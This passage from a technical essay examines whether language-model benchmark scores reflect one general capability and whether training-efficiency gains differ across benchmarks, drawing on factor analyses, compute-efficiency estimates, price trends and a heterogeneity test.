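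| Period | Models | Share of first component | Second eigenvalue, as published | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

The published second eigenvalues are too large. Krakauer appears to standardise each column with a standard deviation that divides by the number of models, n, and then to compute correlations by dividing by n − 1. This gives every benchmark a variance of n/(n − 1) instead of 1 and inflates the eigenvalues by the same factor. In the last period, the first component's 64% corresponds to an eigenvalue of 2.56, and adding the published second eigenvalue of 1.88 would exceed the total of 4. Dividing 1.88 by 4/3, the factor for four models, gives 1.41, which fits.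 For the two middle periods, the corrected values match those in Krakauer's appendix. The percentages are unaffected because the factor cancels.

The corrected 1.41 is unremarkable, since the non-zero eigenvalues of such a small table average at least 1.33. The 64% share could reflect a weakened general factor, none at all, or even a strong one. Four columns of random numbers for four models would give the first component about 60% on average. A strong factor also remains possible because the mean correlation in the last period was 0.43, and a single correlation of that size from four models has a 95% confidence interval from −0.91 to 0.98, which includes 0.90, the mean for the period with the 92% share. Averaging six correlations reduces this uncertainty only somewhat, because they all come from the same four models.

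Krakauer calls the last period's result descriptive and relies more on a comparison using five benchmarks. In that comparison, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and for 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to real divergence between models, arguing that a time trend hardly matters within six months. But the earlier period lasted 13 months, long enough for MATH scores to rise by 37 points at Krakauer's estimated rate of 34 points a year, so the trend probably inflated the 92%. Chance could also explain the difference. The two shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.89 and 0.72, and for a single pair of benchmarks that gap is less than one standard error.

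Two other tests add models to the analysis one at a time. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%, and a permutation test for a change point gave p = 0.004. But consecutive values share all but one of their models, so the real sequence drifts smoothly, unlike the shuffled ones. Krakauer acknowledges this problem.

The second test measures how far the first component's weights rotate when a new model is added. In the analysis of five benchmarks, adding DeepSeek V3 produced the largest rotation, 6.4 degrees. Krakauer interprets this as a change in what general intelligence means for language models. However, two sets of weights 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.994, so each model's general score would barely change from one set to the other. The general factor may well have weakened as developers specialised,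 but there are too few data to establish this.

### What remains beneath the general component

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five-benchmark scores and correlated the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. The strongest positive correlations were between MATH and GPQA Diamond (0.59) and between GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53). Krakauer interprets these pairs as a reasoning cluster and an execution cluster, and the negative correlations as trade-offs between abilities.

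Subtracting the first component produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in that component, so each model's five remainders must sum to nearly zero. Five variables with equal variances that always sum to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25, so the observed average of −0.24 is not evidence of trade-offs.

The two positive pairs have better support because they also stand out when only the time trend is removed. In the detrended data, GSM8K correlates at 0.90 with HumanEval, and MATH at 0.86 with GPQA Diamond, but GSM8K correlates at only 0.47 with GPQA Diamond. Parallel analysis did not retain a second component, but it could not have done so, because the first component explains 90% of the variance. The other four eigenvalues therefore sum to just 0.5, and the threshold for the second was 1.48.

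The pairs may still reflect a difficulty factor, since GSM8K and HumanEval are the easier tests and MATH and GPQA Diamond the harder ones. Grouping by subject would have paired the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH. The correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was also unstable. After subtracting each period's own first component, Krakauer found a correlation of 0.92 among the seven models of 2023 and early 2024, but 0.13 among the seven that followed.

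### Model size and base model

Models released on the same day can differ greatly in size. To remove the effect of size, Kearns fitted an S-curve in the logarithm of parameter count to the scores on each BIG-Bench Hard subtask and subtracted it. Size accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variance in each subtask's scores. The mean correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the correlation remained. Some of what remained may still come from training compute, which parameter count measures poorly.

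Kearns argues that the general factor is a proxy for size, partly by comparing factor models. An ordinary factor analysis gave one factor with 72% of the common variance, whereas a model that includes size as a cause of the skills gave two large factors, with 41% and 36%. But the second analysis also converted the scores to logits, and a version with logits but without size gave nearly the same factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The conversion therefore seems to have split the general factor, and including size made little difference.

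Many entries on open leaderboards are fine-tuned from the same few base models, which also makes benchmark scores correlate. Suppose 100 versions of a weak base model average 30 points on each of two benchmarks, while 100 versions of a strong one average 60. Within each group, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the two benchmarks are uncorrelated. Across all 200 models, the correlation between the benchmarks is 0.90.

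Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, controlled for the base model in scores for more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks. They assumed that the same skills determine benchmark scores for every base model, and that these skills influence one another in a fixed order, though the strengths of the influences can differ between base models. These differences help identify the skills, which correlations alone can't do because rotated versions of the skills fit them equally well.

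A model with three skills fit the scores well for versions of four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 series and two from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series. In this model, general reasoning influences instruction following, which influences advanced mathematics, though the first link is less certain than the second. Adding two smaller base models turned the first skill into a contrast between reasoning and instruction following and left the other two much the same, according to the project's web page.

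Jin and colleagues tested the second link by fine-tuning three base models on about 500 examples of instruction following, and scores on a hard mathematics benchmark rose. This is stronger evidence than the fitted model because the researchers changed the models' training and measured the effect on mathematics scores. They suggest that some gains in mathematics scores after such training come from better instruction following rather than better mathematical reasoning. If so, an efficiency multiplier calculated on that benchmark would overstate how much the recipe improved mathematical reasoning.

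Comparing fine-tuned versions of one base model holds the base's size, release date and pre-training compute constant. But it also holds the pre-training recipe constant, so the results concern fine-tuning and can't show whether better pre-training raises all skills together.

### One ability, or many that overlap

Even after a perfect adjustment for date, size and base model, the general factor could have several explanations. *One Capability or Many?* notes that strong positive correlations are equally consistent with one ability and with several that improve together. Psychologists have debated the same question about human test scores for over a century.

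Krakauer suggests that Spearman's single ability might correspond, in language models, to a mechanism that comes from the transformer architecture or training to predict text. If so, future gains would be uniform except for measurement error and anything specific to individual benchmarks.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a general factor can arise without a general ability, if each test draws on many small, independent abilities. Suppose there are 100 such abilities and each test uses a random 80. Two tests then share 64 of them on average. If all abilities vary equally and count equally, the tests correlate at 64/80, or 0.80.

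Under this explanation, uneven progress looks more uniform when each test uses many abilities. Suppose compute improves all 100 abilities equally, and a new recipe improves 10 of them. A test that uses 80 abilities includes 8 of the improved ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the typical multiplier is 4, most of these tests will have multipliers between about 3.2 and 4.9. A test that uses only 20 abilities includes 2 improved ones on average, with the same standard deviation, so most of these tests would have multipliers between about 1.7 and 9.2.

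Abilities may also start out independent and reinforce one another as they develop, which psychologists call mutualism. For instance, a model that learns to program might pick up habits of step-by-step reasoning that help with mathematics. Gains would be uneven at first and become more uniform with further training, provided the skills help each other. In the order that Jin and colleagues found, better instruction following improves mathematics, but not the reverse, so a gain in mathematics would not spread to other skills.

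Shared training data could also explain the dominant factor, since developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, but only if models differ in how much of that text they have absorbed. Data that every model learned equally well would raise all their scores by the same amount, which could not produce correlations. Some of the shared text comes from the benchmarks themselves. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) cites an estimate that training exposed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to about 4.7 million benchmark samples, and evidence that such exposure raises scores considerably. If memorised questions produced much of the general factor, newly written and private benchmarks would correlate less with the rest, and training recipes that add more of the shared text would raise scores less on the new and private benchmarks.

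### Deep and contingent worlds

Developers may also have created the general factor themselves by working on many unrelated skills at once. Epoch AI contrasts two extreme cases that produce nearly the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

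Some AI systems have had narrow abilities and others more general ones. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict web text, yet they outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

The second component, which has Claude models at one end, is slight evidence for the contingent world according to Epoch AI, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics too. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as simulated work environments for particular industries, may be stronger evidence. But such training might also improve other skills, which would make the spending compatible with the deep world.

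A better test would use an unusual benchmark whose questions no model has seen. Scores on it should follow general capability in the deep world but need not in the contingent world. Epoch AI points out that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what developers put into its training data. It adds that the well-known benchmarks are not a fair sample, because those on which the best models do badly attract the most attention. The image version of Raven's matrices may be an unusual test of this kind. It hardly correlated with standard benchmarks in Haznitrama and colleagues' small sample, but a weakness in reading images could explain that without any difference in reasoning.

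Developers could run a more direct experiment by training two copies of a model with the same compute, giving one extra material on a single skill, and comparing the two on all other skills. Jin and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment using fine-tuning. Their result suggests some transfer between skills, though it can't distinguish better mathematics from better compliance with the instructions.

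The two worlds differ most in the effects of individual improvements. Suppose one team's work during a year improves mathematics scores as much as four times the compute would but doesn't affect coding, while another team's work does the reverse. Comparing last year's model with this year's, which includes both improvements, gives a multiplier of 4 on both subjects, as in the deep world, but measuring either improvement separately gives a multiplier of 4 on one subject and 1 on the other.

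In the contingent world, yearly gains are therefore uniform only while developers spread their effort evenly. If they moved all their mathematics researchers to coding, the yearly multiplier for mathematics would fall to 1, even if the general factor had explained 90% of the variance in every earlier table. Epoch AI expects capabilities to keep improving broadly in this world too, but only as long as growth and investment let developers pay for each skill.

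## Efficiency gains measured on a common index and on separate benchmarks

Several groups have estimated how quickly better recipes reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Most measure capability with a single index, so they get one rate for all skills and can't detect whether the rate differs between skills. A few studies apply the same method to two or more benchmarks and could detect such differences if they are larger than the error in the estimates.

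### Yearly rates from one index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models capability as k log F + b, where F is training compute and b reflects the recipe, and estimates the yearly efficiency gain from the growth of b. Models of different sizes in one family share a recipe, so the slope of capability against log F within the family gives k. The average k across three generations of Llama, with four models each, is 0.168. For any other model, b is its capability minus k log F. Among models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, with a range from 1 to 50.

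The paper also tried other choices, all with the same capability numbers.

| Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama, models with record capability | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| k from Llama, models with record b | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| k from all models with known compute, record capability | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Regression of capability on compute and release date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10 | 2 to 400 |

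The third estimate is probably too low. Newer models tend to be trained with both more compute and better recipes, so when one line is fitted to all the models, the estimated effect of compute includes some of the effect of the recipes.

The direct comparison does not require an estimate of k. It starts with the first model in a narrow band of capability and tracks the later models in that band that used less compute than any before them. The slope of that sequence is the yearly gain. Across ten overlapping bands, the gains ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. The result depends heavily on individual models. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gives 300 times a year and the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gives 10, although they share two-thirds of their width. In an extreme case, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute.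 At that pace, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 240 million times.

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used nearly the same method on models from 2023 to 2025, but with an index from Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen scores on the index, the researcher tracked the smallest amount of training compute any model had used to reach it. The median efficiency gain was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores was close to 60-fold. Gains at individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold.

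These figures describe catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls, and catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier. Developers can use distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the compute used to train the large model isn't counted in the small one's total. Epoch AI's 2026 review of research on software progress gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models that the paper identifies as distilled, whereas the MIRI estimate deliberately includes distilled models.

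Critics replied that the MIRI estimate is too high even for catch-up. Developers increasingly tune models to well-known benchmarks, and more of the questions leak into training data over time. Later models are also more likely to have had reasoning training, which lets them raise their scores by generating long chains of reasoning before they answer. This uses compute when the model runs, which isn't counted in training compute. The researcher accepted tuning and leaks as limitations. He or she defended counting reasoning training as progress because it is a new method that became common, like the transformer, but granted that the trade between the two kinds of compute might make the comparison unfair. The researcher's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In its review, Epoch AI estimates about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and warns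 that the evidence is poor.

### Why the spread between methods is not dispersion

Estimates of the efficiency gain range from 3 to 60 times a year. Each comes from a single index, and they differ because they define the gain differently, choose different models, or estimate the value of compute differently, so the range doesn't show that progress is uneven.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, make it possible to compare the two kinds of spread. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They regressed the logit of the score on the logarithm of training compute, with separate constants for three release periods and for the developers. The period constants measure progress common to the field. From early 2023 to late 2024, this progress was equivalent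 to multiplying training compute by 7.5, or by about 3.4 a year.

The same data also give much larger estimates. The least compute any major developer used to reach a score of 15%, after correction for guessing, fell by a factor of 50. With smaller developers included, it fell by a factor of almost 8,000. Estimates from this one benchmark differ by a factor of up to about 1,000 because the 7.5 describes the average recipe, while the larger figures follow the model that used the least compute at each date and so include any advantage its developer had.

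When Mertens and colleagues ran the same regression on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH, they got a factor of 11 instead of 7.5, a ratio of about 1.5. This is dispersion across benchmarks, since the method and the period are the same and only the benchmark differs.

Individual models differ much more. After accounting for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th percentile on MMLU-Pro, and 186 times as effectively on MATH Level 5. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers targeted mathematics, which is plausible. But the spread would also be wider if mathematics scores rose more slowly with compute, because the regression converts unexplained differences in score into compute by dividing them by the rate at which scores rise with compute.

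### What reasoning training was worth

Reasoning training is a good case for measuring dispersion because it is a single, large change to how models are trained. OpenAI's o1, the first model trained this way, probably started from GPT-4o. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

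The calculation fits an S-curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's earlier models, finds the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divides that figure by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, the resulting multiplier for o1 at its high setting was about 9. Epoch AI repeated this for MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for an American mathematics competition), for other OpenAI models, and for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The multipliers lay between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

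Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget had a multiplier 4 times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. If the range from 1 to 100 were a 95% interval for each estimate, and the errors were independent, a ratio of 4 could easily be due to chance. But the errors probably tend to move together, because both estimates use the same guesses about compute, so the ratio may be more accurate than either estimate alone.

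Reasoning barely raised scores on some benchmarks. Epoch AI compared average scores with and without reasoning on every benchmark for which it had suitable pairs of models. The difference was essentially zero on about 10% of them and exceeded 5 percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning models show little advantage on GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI also reportedly found minimal improvement in personal writing and editing for o1-preview. The multiplier on such tasks is close to 1, compared with about 10 elsewhere for the same change to the recipe.

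A possible reason is that mathematics answers are easy to check, which gives training a clear signal, while fiction is hard to grade. GeoBench may also depend on how well a model reads images. Epoch AI finds both explanations plausible but lists exceptions. Reasoning models do better on VPCT, which also uses images. Several of them also beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended answers, even though GPT-4.5 has a reputation for good writing and probably had more training compute.

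These multipliers combine the effects of better training and more tokens per question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking increases its output by a further factor of 10 to 20. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the training and the extra thinking contributed about equally to the gain. Extra thinking probably helps more on competition problems than on factual questions, so some of the spread in the multipliers may reflect how the testers ran the models.

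Pre-training recipes are harder to compare because public models differ in so many ways at once. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran controlled experiments that combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years. They trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks consisting mostly of multiple-choice questions. Better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and better model recipes the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. Multiplying these factors gives 44, but the combined gain was only about 15, based on the joint rate of 1.57 a year.

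Patel and Han expect that benchmarks for coding or problem-solving would show very different efficiency gains, and their result for the Pile illustrates why. Models trained on the Pile, which includes research papers, program code and legal opinions, scored much worse on OLMES than models trained on an older collection of ordinary web pages. Patel and Han suggest that much of this specialised text hardly helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The Pile's code might well have reversed the ranking on a coding benchmark, but they didn't run one, so it is still only a prediction that gains from pre-training data vary widely between benchmarks.

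### Falling prices, benchmark by benchmark

The most complete set of rates for separate benchmarks comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), which measures how prices changed from April 2024 to November 2025. It calculates each model's cost on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens used by the price per token. For each benchmark, it then regresses the logarithm of this cost on the date and the logit of the score to estimate the yearly fall in the price of a fixed score. The main sample includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Brackets show 90% intervals.

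| Sample | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbeaten models | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) |
| Unbeaten open-weight models | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | – |
| All models | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) |
| All open-weight models | 1.2 (0.6 to 2.4) | 2.7 (1.4 to 5.2) | – |

The price of running a model can fall by a different factor than the compute needed to train it. Training compute is roughly 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, while the cost of generating a token depends mainly on the number of parameters. Suppose a new recipe reaches the old score with the same number of parameters and half the training tokens. Its multiplier on training compute is 2, but the model costs as much to run as before. If the recipe instead reaches that score with half the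 parameters and twice the tokens, the multiplier is 1 and the running cost halves.

Prices also reflect hardware, competition and the length of answers. *The Price of Progress* uses open-weight models, which anyone can host, to reduce the influence of profit margins, and adjusts for a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs. The remaining fall in price, about a factor of 3 a year, is its estimate of the gain from better algorithms. The hardware adjustment divides every benchmark's rate by the same number, so Mock AIME became cheaper 2.2 times as fast as GPQA Diamond with or without it.

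Answer length doesn't cancel in this way. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts the output tokens that successive models need for the tasks they can solve, and finds that the savings depend on the benchmark. Two benchmarks could therefore show different price trends even if training efficiency had improved equally on both. The token counts may understate the savings, because newer models also solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens.

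### Does the difference exceed the error?

Meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that combines results from several studies, has a standard test for whether a set of estimates differ by more than their errors. One can apply it to the main sample of prices. Let x_j be the natural logarithm of benchmark j's yearly fall and s_j its standard error. A 90% interval spans about 3.29 standard errors, so s_j is the logarithm of the upper limit divided by the lower limit, over 3.29. More precise estimates receive more weight, w_j = 1/s_j². The weighted mean and the heterogeneity statistic are

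x̄ = Σ w_j x_j / Σ w_j

Q = Σ w_j (x_j − x̄)².

| Benchmark | x | s | Weight | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.67 | 0.47 | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Mock AIME | 2.46 | 0.49 | 4.2 | 0.84 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.54 | 1.17 | 0.7 | 0.16 |

The weighted mean is 2.01, which corresponds to a fall by a factor of 7.5 each year. Q is 1.5. If all three benchmarks had the same true rate and their errors were independent, Q would average 2, one less than the number of benchmarks, and would exceed 1.5 nearly half the time (p = 0.47). The sample of all models gives Q = 2.9 and p = 0.24. Neither result shows more variation between benchmarks than error alone would produce.

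But the test had little power to detect differences between benchmarks. The ratio of 2.2 between Mock AIME and GPQA Diamond has a 95% interval from 0.6 to 8.3. The true ratio would have to be about 6.6 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between these two benchmarks. The test would usually miss a difference large enough to matter for forecasts, such as a factor of 2 or 3 each year.

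The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. Many of the same models appear in all three regressions, and an unusually cheap model may lower the price of every benchmark at once. Such shared errors cancel in the ratio. If the errors for Mock AIME and GPQA Diamond correlated at more than about 0.65, the difference between the two benchmarks' rates would be significant at the 5% level. But the published standard errors may be too small, because a model whose price changed enters the data several times. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 138 data points from 93 models. The best solution would be to resample whole models and recalculate all the rates together, which would account for both problems.

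The gap also depends on the sample. Among unbeaten open-weight models, the two rates are almost identical, at 4.6 and 4.7. Within GPQA Diamond alone, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7 for the lowest. That difference is much larger than any between benchmarks, and someone comparing two benchmarks of different difficulty could easily mistake it for a difference between skills.

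### Do similar benchmarks have similar multipliers?

Even a large Q would show only that the multipliers differ. To conclude that they differ because of skills, one would also need to find that benchmarks with similar loadings have similar multipliers, as the weighted-average formula predicts.

The following multipliers are invented. Each has a standard error of 0.3 on the natural-log scale, or a factor of 1.35, and the errors are independent. Case 2 has the same six numbers as case 1, with two swapped.

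| Benchmark | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Mathematics 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Mathematics 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Knowledge 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Knowledge 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Knowledge 3 | 5 | 5 |

Q is 15.0 in both cases, with p = 0.01, so the multipliers almost certainly differ. Q is the sum of a part between the two groups and a part within them. In case 1, 11.9 of the 15.0 lies between the groups and 3.1 within them, where error alone would produce about 4. Two multipliers, one for mathematics and one for knowledge, therefore describe these data adequately. In case 2, only 0.2 lies between the groups and 14.8 within them. The multipliers differ mainly among benchmarks within the groups, so separate multipliers for mathematics and knowledge would explain almost none of the variation.

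No published set of multipliers is large enough to split this way. The closest substitute is to check whether estimates for mathematics differ from those for other subjects when both use the same method.

| Source and quantity | Mathematics | Other subject | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, training compute, early 2023 to late 2024 | MATH Level 5 | MMLU-Pro | 1.5 |
| *The Price of Progress*, yearly fall in price, unbeaten models | Mock AIME | GPQA Diamond | 2.2 |
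| Epoch AI, reasoning training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mock AIME | GPQA Diamond | 4 |

Mathematics is ahead in all three comparisons. This agreement is more persuasive than any single ratio, but the three aren't independent evidence, because their data overlap in time and partly in models. Reasoning training, which especially helps with mathematics, spread during that period and may explain the result in all three.

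The multipliers from the two mathematics tests also don't agree well. Epoch AI found that reasoning training had a higher multiplier on Mock AIME than on MATH Level 5 for OpenAI's models, but a lower one for Claude. If both tests measured the same skill, their multipliers should have been equal for both developers. Either the errors are considerable or the tests load on somewhat different skills. Tests on the same subject may not have similar loadings. In Krakauer's data, once the time trend was removed, MATH grouped with GPQA Diamond rather than with the easier mathematics of GSM8K. A proper test would take the loadings from a factor analysis of one set of models and the multipliers from another.

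### Contamination, ceilings and small samples

Some differences between benchmarks may come from tuning and leaked questions instead of skills. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checks for this by estimating capabilities separately from benchmarks on which a leading developer has published a score and from the rest. Estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher on average. This gap isn't statistically significant, because random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps that large. With k = 0.168, though, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of 2 in compute, which is as large as some of the ratios in the table above.

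The paper's list of benchmarks makes this a real concern for the reasoning results. Developers had published scores on GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and Mock AIME, where the gain from reasoning training was about 10, but not on GeoBench or the fiction test, where the gain was small. VPCT is a counterexample, because models improved on it even though developers had published no scores for it.

Mertens and colleagues' regression shows roughly how much a ceiling magnifies errors. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the logit of a model's MMLU-Pro score. At that rate, a one-point error changes the multiplier by a factor of 1.12 if the true score is 50%, and by a factor of about 1.9 if it is 95%. A benchmark that the newest models have nearly solved will therefore tend to have an extreme multiplier, either high or low.

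When there are few models, one unusual model can determine the rate. The main price estimate for SWE-bench Verified rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes a price increase. In the MIRI analysis, leaving out Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowered the weighted average from 57× to 44× per year, although the median stayed at 16×.

### Multipliers that grow with compute

Benchmarks that measure the same skill can have different multipliers if they distinguish between models at different levels of compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the scaling exponents were −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for transformers. If these exponents hold, giving the transformer ten times the compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. Suppose an easy benchmark distinguishes between models trained with around 10²² FLOP, and a hard one between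 models trained with around 10²⁴. A change with the same effect on scaling would have a multiplier about 6 times as large on the hard benchmark.

Adding a second skill to the one-skill model might fit this gap, but it would misrepresent the cause. The model would treat the hard benchmark's multiplier as a permanent property of that benchmark, but the easy benchmark would show the same multiplier at the same compute if its scores could still reflect the difference. Estimating the multiplier at several levels of compute avoids this problem, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too few frontier models at widely different scales to do so. Its direct comparison shows that yearly gains do not increase steadily with capability, since they are only 2 times a year in the two highest capability bands.

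The effect may have been very large in the past. The changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested at small scale accounted for a gain of less than 10 times. When they extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the total gain was 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that came from the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better split of compute between parameters and training data, both of which become more valuable as compute grows. This is a long extrapolation. According to Epoch AI's review, the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the result goes up to about 10²³.

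The dependence of efficiency gains on compute may matter less for recent models. Gundlach and colleagues found almost the same exponent for a modern transformer as for one without the main improvements since 2017, so the efficiency multiplier from those improvements barely changes with compute. Their experiments didn't cover reasoning training or better data. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, in which case its multiplier would shrink as compute grows.

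When the exponents differ, even the yearly rate depends on which older recipe is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers trained with more compute each year. These models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2. Two benchmarks whose rates come from different reference recipes could therefore show very different progress for the same series of models, so a table of multipliers needs the same reference recipe for every column.
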